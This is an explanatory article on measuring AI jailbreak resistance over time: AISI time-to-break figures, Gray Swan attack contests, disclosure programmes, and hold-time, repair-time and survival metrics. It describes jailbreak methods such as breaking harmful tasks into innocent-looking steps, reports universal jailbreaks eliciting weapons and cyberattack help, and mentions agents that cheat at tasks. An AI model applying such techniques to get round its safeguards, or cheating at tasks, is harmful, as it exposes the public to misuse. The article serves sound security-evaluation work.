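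Testers could count negative flips for chatbots from results they already have, as long as they saved the result for each request. They would also need to run the old version twice as a control, because a chatbot's replies vary from run to run and some requests will flip even if nothing has changed. If each of 100 requests has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a harmful reply, two runs of the same version will produce nearly five apparent negative flips on average. Testers would subtract the number of flips between the two runs of the old version from the number between the old and new versions.

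### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked. Their success rate has stayed at 100 per cent, so by that measure the safeguards have not improved.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives the time an expert needed to develop an attack on a model's safeguards against biological misuse. For two leading models released six months apart, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well.

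Whether the extra seven hours matter depends on the attacker. A well-funded group with its own experts would break either model. A person with little skill and one evening could probably have broken the first by looking up the attack, but AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one that broke the second.

The comparison favors the newer model in one respect. In the first test the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, while in the second the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The 10 minutes exclude the time somebody had spent inventing the public attack. If the second jailbreak became public, the next attacker might also need only 10 minutes, until the developer blocked it. The seven hours are therefore the time needed for a first break. How much protection that provides depends on whether the attack stays secret and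 how fast the developer blocks it.

The comparison may also understate the progress, because the testers improve too. Davies, an AISI tester, calls time to break "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* and says the team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. Seven hours of work by a more experienced team may therefore indicate more resistance than seven hours would have earlier. AISI could check this by having newly recruited experts who know none of the team's earlier methods attack both models.

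Two models are also too few to establish a trend, and the choice of models and requests makes an enormous difference. Davies gives some rough times for recent systems:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| One model, different requests | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Someone could pick pairs from these figures to show either rapid progress or none. AISI acknowledges this, but its report doesn't name the two models behind the 40-fold increase, so readers can't check how typical that pair is.

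AISI attributes the progress to developers' work on safeguards, such as separate programs that monitor conversations. Greater capability by itself seems to add little, so developers can't assume that a more capable model is harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

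Users of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, can cheaply remove the training that makes the models refuse requests. The developer can't patch copies that other people run, so there is no repair time to measure for those copies.

AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That is slightly less than the seven hours for the older model, but this later figure doesn't extend the series because the jailbreak was for cyberattacks and the earlier times were for biological misuse. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify how well the final safeguards worked because of a configuration problem in the version that OpenAI had deployed.

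### Private tests and public contests

AISI's hours are expensive, and few organisations could repeat the exercise for every new release. The security company Gray Swan runs a larger and more automated operation. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public website with results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the site went online on 1 December 2026. Some of the benchmarks don't involve attackers, such as one that counts how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Two of the security benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4 per cent on the chemical test and 2.9 per cent on the biological one, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7 and 6.2 per cent.

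The attacks come from public contests, in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are. Gray Swan has held 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. It keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, and puts a measurement date on each chart.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that a benchmark is traditionally a fixed test set that people reuse so that results are comparable. But a fixed set of attacks gets easier to resist as developers learn to block them. If the tester replaces the attacks, as in a rolling set of tests, the new scores no longer mean the same as the old ones. Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection has already reached version 2.0.

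In this invented example, testers first ran each model on the attacks that were current when it came out. They can link the two sets of attacks by running both models on both sets.

| Attack success rate | Older attacks | Newer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 6% | 15% |
| Newer model | 2% | 6% |

The newer model is much harder to break, but the attackers have also become better, so each model scored 6 per cent on its release day. To see both changes, readers also need the older model's score against the newer attacks, which is 15 per cent. Testers have to measure that score before the developer withdraws the older model. Putting a date on each chart helps readers see which scores to be careful with, but they still need the older model's later score.

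Keeping the items private only partly prevents contamination. Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the items there, so their secrecy depends on what the developer does with the incoming text. Developers can also learn the same attack methods elsewhere, since contestants are free to try them on other models.

New models may have another advantage, because they are tested with attacks developed against other models. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that between 15 and 50 per cent of attacks from a Gray Swan contest also worked on other models. At least half of the attacks may therefore fail against a model released after the contest just because people developed them against the models that took part. Attacks could succeed more often once contestants have had time with the new model, even if it hasn't changed.

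In the contest of November 2026, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about a quarter, found all the successful attacks. Participants made 5.7 million attempts in total, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. If every attempt had carried that chance, anyone who tried 100 times would have had a 94 per cent chance of at least one break. Many of those who broke nothing may have given up early, but skill must also have been very uneven, and the successful quarter averaged 133 breaks each. The success rate per attempt therefore depends heavily on who takes part. Comparisons between models within one contest are safer, and there the rates ranged from 0.3 per cent for the hardest model to 11.4 per cent for the easiest. Comparing these rates with those from a contest a year earlier would mix changes in the models with changes in the participants.

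Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the companies it scores. Its *Latest News* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its security platform, and both do well on the tracker. Companies that pay for security testing might well build more secure models, so their good scores don't show bias. But outsiders can't rerun tests whose items are private, so they have to rely on Gray Swan's promise to publish every result.

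### What only the company can see

A company that runs a system has logs of real attacks that outside testers don't have. The four-phase cycle derived from Facebook's description of its defences suggests four dates to take from these logs: when an attack began, when staff noticed it, when their response started to work, and when the attackers found another way in.

Two of those dates depend on what attackers did, so the company has to reconstruct them afterwards, and it can do that only for attacks it has noticed. As a result, a careless company can look better than a careful one. Suppose two companies each suffer ten attacks, five obvious and five subtle. The first notices all ten and takes two days to repair the flaw behind each obvious attack and 30 days for each subtle one, an average of 16 days. The second notices only the five obvious attacks and also repairs those flaws in two days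 each. It can truthfully report an average repair time of two days, although the five subtle attacks are still going on.

Companies also change the score without changing how well the system tells harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, Anthropic says it gave Claude Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models. The margin is the set of harmless or low-risk requests that the classifiers block along with the harmful ones they resemble. Anthropic accepted more false positives to be more confident that the classifiers would catch harmful requests.

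That may well be the right decision for a dangerous subject, and Anthropic is open about the downside, but it complicates comparisons between versions. If attacks succeed less often against Fable 5 than against its predecessor, the classifiers may have become more accurate, or Anthropic may have moved the threshold, or both. Readers can't tell which without the false positive rates of both models.

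Results from outside testers often pass through the company as well. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a case in which evaluators may publish independently, but only after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their work. The company also published its own summary of the main findings. Review is legitimate because a report might contain a working jailbreak, but it also lets the company remove findings that are merely embarrassing.

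Even slightly selective publication can produce a false trend over several versions. If a system's true attack success rate stays at 10 per cent while test results vary by chance between 5 and 15 per cent, a company that publishes a result only when it is lower than the last published one will report a series such as 13, 10, 8 and 6 per cent. These results are all genuine, but the system has not improved. The usual protection is to announce each test before running it and publish the result whatever it is.

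### How long a known jailbreak stays open

When someone outside the company finds a jailbreak and wants it fixed, their report may not reach the people who could fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in their August article, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, that this is common. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

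Both authors have experience reporting security problems to AI developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for problems with its models. The email included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at many developers. The companies listen to its findings, but they dispute how serious the problems are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act.

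The existing routes for reporting jailbreaks have drawbacks too. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay accepted researchers for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers sign agreements not to disclose what they find, and Anthropic's applies even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. The companies judge the severity of each report themselves, by criteria the researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer who likes to advertise how well its models withstand testing has a reason to rate reports as less severe. A researcher may also be unsure whether the agreement allows them to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

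These agreements distort the public record of hold times. If a researcher breaks a model in its first week and is never allowed to say so, outsiders will count the model as unbroken. FAR.AI's leaderboard can also miss successful attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that held in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, yet less than a week after that announcement, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. A published score is therefore an upper bound on a system's security, because there may be attacks the tester has never seen.

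Anthropic's handling of cyber jailbreaks shows that a more open arrangement is possible. The US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after someone allegedly found a narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic has since opened a programme through which anyone can report such jailbreaks without signing an agreement. Researchers may tell other developers about the weakness, and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why it is more open than Anthropic's weapons programme, since the weapons risks are no smaller.

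Google's reason for not having such a programme is that problems of this kind need long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The experiments by Peng and colleagues support this reply for known strategies and prepared variants, but they don't show that the block would survive an attacker who studied it. Google may therefore be right that a lasting repair needs long-term work, but wrong to leave people without a way to report the problem.

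Poor reporting plausibly delays repairs, but the evidence for this is limited to missing reporting channels and individual experiences. Nobody has published repair times comparing companies with good and bad channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer at once and allow a limited time for repairs before publication. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. Computer security has had an organisation of this kind, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

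A time-to-fix statistic depends heavily on its starting date. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak on 1 March, reaches someone who can act on it on 10 April, and sees it stop working on 15 April. The company could report a repair time of five days, although users were exposed for 45. A clearing house could record when a report arrived, whether or not the company acknowledged it. It would also have to count the jailbreaks that remain open. Otherwise a company could improve its average by quickly repairing only the easy ones.

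## The metrics compared on one worked example

Even with a complete public record of hold and repair times, readers would still have to decide which system is safer based on the kind of harm they fear. Two invented systems show how far the metrics can disagree.

### A slow repair outweighs a good score

System A is hard to break but slow to repair, and System B is easier to break but quick to repair.

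| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before a break | 5% | 15% |
| Hold time | 20 days | 10 days |
| Repair time | 30 days | 2 days |
| Attack success during a break | 60% | 60% |

A one-shot test on release day scores A at 5 per cent and B at 15 per cent, so A looks three times as secure. A also holds for twice as long as B.

Average exposure is the attack success rate over a whole cycle, from one release to the next. If attackers make the same number of attempts every day, it is

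(hold time × rate before the break + repair time × rate after it) / (hold time + repair time).

For A this is (20 × 5 + 30 × 60)/50, or 38 per cent. For B it is (10 × 15 + 2 × 60)/12, or 22.5 per cent. A is broken 60 per cent of the time and B about 17 per cent, although A breaks about 7 times a year and B about 30.

The release-day score hardly affects A's average. If A's developers stopped every attack before each break, average exposure would fall only from 38 to 36 per cent. They could match B by cutting the repair time from 30 days to about 9, or by lengthening the hold time from 20 days to about 64. Both changes have the same effect because, with the two success rates fixed, the average depends only on the ratio of repair time to hold time.

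### More attempts during a break

Attackers are unlikely to keep up a steady pace. *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000), an article on flaws in ordinary software, sketches a typical pattern in which intrusions increase from the discovery of a flaw until a patch or workaround appears. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, measured part of this pattern with records from 11 million computers. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before public disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude.

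If attempts rise only tenfold during a break, each day of repair counts ten times in the average. A's exposure becomes (20 × 5 + 300 × 60)/320, or about 57 per cent, and B's becomes (10 × 15 + 20 × 60)/30, or 45 per cent.

The gap in harm has widened even though the gap between the percentages has narrowed. On an ordinary day with 100 attempts, A used to let through an average of 38 attacks and B 22.5. Now that attempts have risen tenfold, A lets through 362 a day and B about 113. Percentages don't show this wider gap because the number of attempts has also risen.

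The rise may also start late enough for fast repair to prevent it, rather than only shorten it. Of the 18 flaws Bilge and Dumitras studied, 15 affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure, so the first attackers mostly used them on a few targets. If the tenfold rise starts only on the sixth day of a break, B's developers have already finished the repair. B's average then stays at 22.5 per cent, while A's is still 56 per cent.

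Schneier (2000) called the whole period a "window of exposure", whose shape depends on how many people can exploit the flaw and how fast the developer patches it. The window closes only when users have installed the patch. For a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, installation happens almost as soon as the patch is released, but for a malware detector on a million laptops it can happen weeks later.

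### Harm done once per break

Average exposure suits harms that add up, such as spam. Like regret, it is a poor measure when the first successful attack does nearly all the damage. In that case the number of breaks is what matters, and A is better because it has about 7 a year, compared with 30 for B.

Many breaks do both kinds of harm. If each break does *h* harm immediately and *d* harm for every day it lasts, the total harm over a year is 7.3*h* + 219*d* with A and 30.4*h* + 61*d* with B. These totals are equal when *h* is about 7*d*, so an operator should prefer A if the immediate harm is greater than about a week of daily harm, and B otherwise.

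Even one-off harm may take a while, which gives the defender a chance to prevent it. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) treats this as a race, which the defender wins only if detection and repair both finish before the harm occurs. In the simplest version, harm and detection are each equally likely to happen at any moment, whatever has happened so far, and they are independent of each other. If harm comes at rate α, detection at rate γ, and the repair itself takes a fixed time *m*, the chance of preventing the harm is

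γ/(α + γ) × e<sup>−αm</sup>.

To apply this to the two systems, we assume that each repair time is split evenly between noticing a break and fixing it. A's developers then need 15 days on average for each step, and B's need one day.

| Average time from break to harm | Harm prevented, A | Harm prevented, B | Harmful breaks a year, A | Harmful breaks a year, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Almost none | 18% | 7.3 | 24.8 |
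| 10 days | 9% | 82% | 6.6 | 5.4 |

With fast harm, A is clearly better. With slower harm, B is slightly better, even though it breaks four times as often.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that an AI assistant is safe to release. The developer keeps testing the safeguards after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because the beginners they consider need weeks or months to carry out an attack. A's 30-day repairs would just meet this developer's one-month deadline.

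The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt misuse. Bilge and Dumitras's figures make that doubtful, although they come from software flaws, which are easier to exploit automatically than advice from a chatbot. More attempts would shorten the three months. Clymer and colleagues also say that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that take much less than days or weeks, and leave those harms to future work.

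### Terms from reliability engineering

Engineers who maintain servers or pumps have long used similar measures. Hold time corresponds to mean time to failure, and repair time to mean time to repair. Mean time between failures, counted from one failure to the next, is the sum of the two, which is 50 days for A and 12 for B. Some engineers use the term for the working period alone. Availability, the share of time a machine works, corresponds to the share of time a system is unbroken, which is 40 per cent for A and 83 per cent for B.

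*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) applies these measures to computer break-ins, along with the reliability function, which is the probability that a system lasts longer than a given time. The reliability function is the right measure for someone who needs protection over a fixed period. If breaks are equally likely on any day, a newly repaired A has a 61 per cent chance of lasting through a ten-day election campaign without a break, and B has a 37 per cent chance. The campaign's organisers might sensibly choose A, despite its worse availability.

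Anyone who borrows these terms has to check when each measurement starts. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) measures mean time to recovery from when the operator detects the problem, so the repair time used here is mean time to detect plus mean time to recovery.

The mean can also hide the worst cases. B's two-day average could come from nine one-day repairs and one 11-day repair, which would put more than half of its broken time in a single break.

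Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, raises a related problem with how companies release fixes. A company that releases each fix as soon as it is ready can have the same mean delay as one that saves fixes for a scheduled release, but the schedule gives attackers longer undisturbed periods to adapt. Omelchenko calculates how much pressure from adapting attackers each process can withstand before the attackers adapt faster than the fixes arrive. With a mean delay of 30 days, releasing every two months lowers that limit by 17.4 per cent compared with continuous release. Monthly releases lower it by 5.2 per cent and fortnightly ones by 1.3 per cent. These results are for invented companies, under assumed rates of adaptation. The simpler advice to report emergency and routine fixes separately doesn't depend on the model, since a few very fast emergency fixes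 can lower the mean enough to hide slow routine ones.

### Attackers are not random failures

An obvious objection to this borrowing is that an attacker, unlike a pump, searches for weaknesses, learns from failed attempts and may keep a discovery secret until it is most useful. An average of past breaks may therefore be a bad guide to the next one.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed the comparison with reliability and also set out the case against it. A system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach, so they replace time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, skill and hours of work. Effort also accounts for attacks that take hardly any time, such as a bribe, and for practice on a different copy of the system. The natural measure is the mean effort to the next breach.

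A hold time in days depends on the attackers' effort as well as on the system. Suppose A's attackers spend a total of 50 hours a day, so its 20-day hold time represents 1,000 hours of work. If A becomes popular and attackers double their effort, the hold time may fall to 10 days even though A hasn't changed.

Even when effort is measured, attackers don't succeed at random. Those who try their best ideas first become less likely to succeed with each further hour, while those who learn from their failures become more likely to. Deep and colleagues' attacker seems to be one that learns, since it made almost no progress for dozens of rounds and then extracted nearly everything in one. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the two tendencies might roughly cancel out. They also point out that an owner usually faces many attackers, one after another, most of whom make only a small effort. To the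 owner, breaks might then occur much as random failures do, even though every attacker acts deliberately.

They also reply, more generally, that the probabilities describe the owner's uncertainty. The owner doesn't know which attack will come next or whether it will work, and this is true whether the cause is malice or bad luck. That is a good reason to use probability, but it doesn't justify any particular formula. Littlewood and colleagues say that the details need experiments. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, reports a pilot experiment on whether researchers could collect the necessary data.

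The reply works best for systems that break often, and no average can be calculated for a system whose first break could be a disaster. Littlewood and colleagues themselves recommend starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those are breached often enough to study.

### Systems that nobody has broken yet

If testers stop after 30 days without breaking the system, they know only that its hold time is longer than 30 days. This result is right-censored, like FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 for each of two unbroken models. Averaging those figures with the $58 and $278 for the other two models would give about $7,100, and that average would nearly double if FAR.AI ran twice as many tests and still broke neither model.

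Leaving out unbroken systems also skews the result, because those are the strongest ones. The usual solution is a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of systems still unbroken after a given time. At each break, the analyst multiplies the previous estimate by the fraction of systems under test just before the break that survived it. The example below uses five invented systems, all released on the same day.

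| Day | What happens | Systems under test just before | Estimated share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One breaks | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 12 | One breaks | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 15 | The developer replaces one, still unbroken | 3 | 60% |
| 20 | One breaks | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 30 | Testing ends with one unbroken | 1 | 30% |

The system that left on day 15 counts as a survivor up to that day and then drops out of the calculation. The median hold time is 20 days, when the curve first falls below 50 per cent. The mean for the three broken systems alone is 12.3 days, and treating the other two as if they had broken on their last day gives 16.4. Both figures are too low. The area under the curve gives a fairer average of 18.4 unbroken days out of the first 30. This average is very uncertain because there are only five systems, and the usual 95 per cent interval for the curve's final value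 of 30 per cent runs from zero to about 77 per cent.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to jailbreaks of AI agents. Its automated attacker breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and tries up to ten plans per task. The paper records which plan first succeeds and treats tasks that survive all ten as censored. Its summary metric, restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD), adds up the share of tasks jailbroken after one plan, after two, and so on up to ten. If two agents are each jailbroken on 60 per cent of tasks, one always by the first plan and the other only by the tenth, their attack success rates are equal but their RMJDs are 6.0 and 0.6. A lower RMJD means that attackers need more plans.

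Survival curves assume that systems that leave a test early would have lasted about as long as those that stay. Developers can violate this assumption, deliberately or not. If the developer in the table replaced its system on day 15 because somebody was about to publish a jailbreak, the system was close to being broken. Counting the replacement as a break lowers the final estimate from 30 to 20 per cent.

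Tian and Rizoiu had this problem with their fake-account detectors. A detector stops monitoring an account after clearing it, so the survival calculation treats that account as censored. But the detector clears the accounts that look most innocent, which it would probably have kept missing. For the detector trained only on archived campaigns, the survival estimate after 25 decisions was 38 per cent, while the miss rate was 43 per cent. Tian and Rizoiu therefore report survival only as a description, alongside the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

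### Counting cycles instead of prompts

Large numbers of prompts can make an evaluation look more certain than it is. A tester who sends 1,000 prompts to each of A's seven versions in a year has 7,000 results but only seven hold times. If a break is equally likely on any day, seven hold times with a mean of 20 days are compatible with a true mean of anywhere between about 11 and 50 days. B's 30 breaks narrow its range to between about 7 and 15 days. (Both are 95 per cent intervals.)

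Attack success rates have the same limit. Suppose the true rate before a break averages 5 per cent across versions, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Treating the 7,000 prompts as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.26 points, but allowing for the differences between versions raises it to about 1.2 points. Testing four times as many versions would halve this larger error, while sending ten times as many prompts would barely change it.

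Successful attacks also come in groups. Littlewood and colleagues observe that after the first breach, some vulnerabilities allow many more with little further effort. A thousand successes with one universal jailbreak are evidence of a single discovery, and a tester who counts them as a thousand separate discoveries will be far too confident.

Detecting a trend takes more cycles than most developers have. If hold times vary only by chance, three successive versions will come out in increasing order one time in six, and four versions one time in 24. Three versions that each held longer than the last are therefore weak evidence of improvement.

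Repairs also may not lengthen the next hold time. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* examined ordinary software, where people put enormous effort into finding and fixing flaws, and could not rule out that the rate of finding new ones stays constant over long periods. This does not show that the repairs achieved nothing, but a developer needs evidence from many cycles to claim that each repair leaves fewer weaknesses to find.

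### All the metrics side by side

The table includes the metrics from the earlier studies as well as those in this example.

| Metric | Data needed | Question answered | How it can mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacks on one version, with a verdict on each | How often do these attacks work? | Weak attacks, a judge that misses successes, or a switch between counting attempts and counting cases |
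| False negative rate at a stated false positive rate | Labelled attacks and legitimate inputs | How many attacks does a detector miss at a tolerable level of false alarms? | Legitimate test inputs that are unusually easy to recognise |
| Security evaluation curve | Results at several attack strengths | How fast does protection fail as attacks get stronger? | It covers only one kind of attack |
| Cost or computing to break | Everything spent up to the first success | What does an attacker have to spend? | Inefficient attackers raise the price, and unbroken systems have only a lower bound |
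| Hold time (attack delay) | Dates of release and break, and attackers' effort | How long does a version last? | Secret breaks, or a system that few people bother to attack |
| Repair time | Dates of break, detection and working fix | How long does a break last? | Starting the clock late, or leaving out breaks that are still open |
| Average exposure and share of time broken | Hold and repair times; for exposure, also success rates before and during breaks | How exposed is the system over a whole cycle? | They hide the number of breaks, and attempts may not be steady |
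| Breaks per year | Dated breaks | How often could one-off harm occur? | Unnoticed breaks, or several breaks counted as one |
| Survival curve and RMJD | Time or budget to each break, including unbroken cases | What share still holds after a given time or budget? | Withdrawing versions that are about to break |
| Regret | The cost of each attack to the attacker, under the actual defence and fixed alternatives | How much worse is reacting than the best fixed plan? | One disaster disappears in the average |
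| AUT | Dated, labelled inputs | How well does a detector do on average over a period? | A steady decline can have the same AUT as a constant score |
| E-AURC and Theil–Sen slope | Dated predictions with confidence scores | Is the detector unsure where it is wrong, and does its performance stay steady? | A detector can be steady and still perform badly |
| RobustDrop and AAF | Attacks on data from different years | Does age make a detector easier to fool? | RobustDrop includes ordinary ageing, and AAF is unreliable when the baseline is near zero |
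| AMD | Successful attacks and an ensemble's votes on them | Would a successful attack leave signs the defender could use? | Obvious fakes lower the score, as perfect copies do |
| Attack success after a repair from a few examples | A few observed attacks, then new cases and variants | Does a repair stop the whole class of attack? | Variants chosen in advance, and no allowance for the time needed to notice the attack |
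| Round-by-round table and fresh-attacker results | Saved attackers and defenders, and newly trained attackers | Has the defender improved, or only got used to one opponent? | "Fresh" attackers that resemble the old ones |
| Attack diversity retention | The text of the attacks in each round | Is the attacker still trying different things? | New wording can hide an old method |
| Worst-case accuracy | Results for every known attack on the same cases | How many cases withstand all the attacks? | Dropping an awkward attack from the list |
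| Performance drop rate | Scores with and without an attack | What share of normal performance does the attack remove? | It can get worse when the system gets safer |
| Negative flips | Results for each case, before and after an update | What did the update break? | Chance variation between runs, or a weak attack on the old version |

### A minimum report

No single number can replace the table, because A and B change places according to the harm in question. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a ranking of malware detectors for Windows, measures performance at release, performance over time and resistance to altered programs separately, with a fourth score for inference, the running of the trained detector. A report on a system that faces repeated attack should likewise keep its results apart. At a minimum, it should give:

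- The success rate of a fixed set of anchor attacks, run on every version. These make versions comparable, although a falling rate is only weak evidence of better security.
- The success rate of fresh attackers against each finished version, including the most successful attacker as well as the average.
- The budget for each attack, in attempts, computing, money and expert hours, and what the attackers knew about the system. Readers also need to know whether the test ended with a break or because the budget ran out.
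- The false positive rate at the threshold used in the attack tests, measured on legitimate inputs like those the system receives in use.
- Hold and repair times for every version, with the dates of release, break, detection and working fix. The longest repair belongs next to the median, and an unbroken version should appear as "more than 30 days", never as 30.
- Regressions, meaning cases that the old version withstood and the new one doesn't, and old attacks that have started working again.

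Fresh attackers are the main expense, and a small company may be able to afford them only for major releases. The dates are easy to record at the time but hard to reconstruct a year later, and without them nobody can calculate average exposure or the number of breaks.
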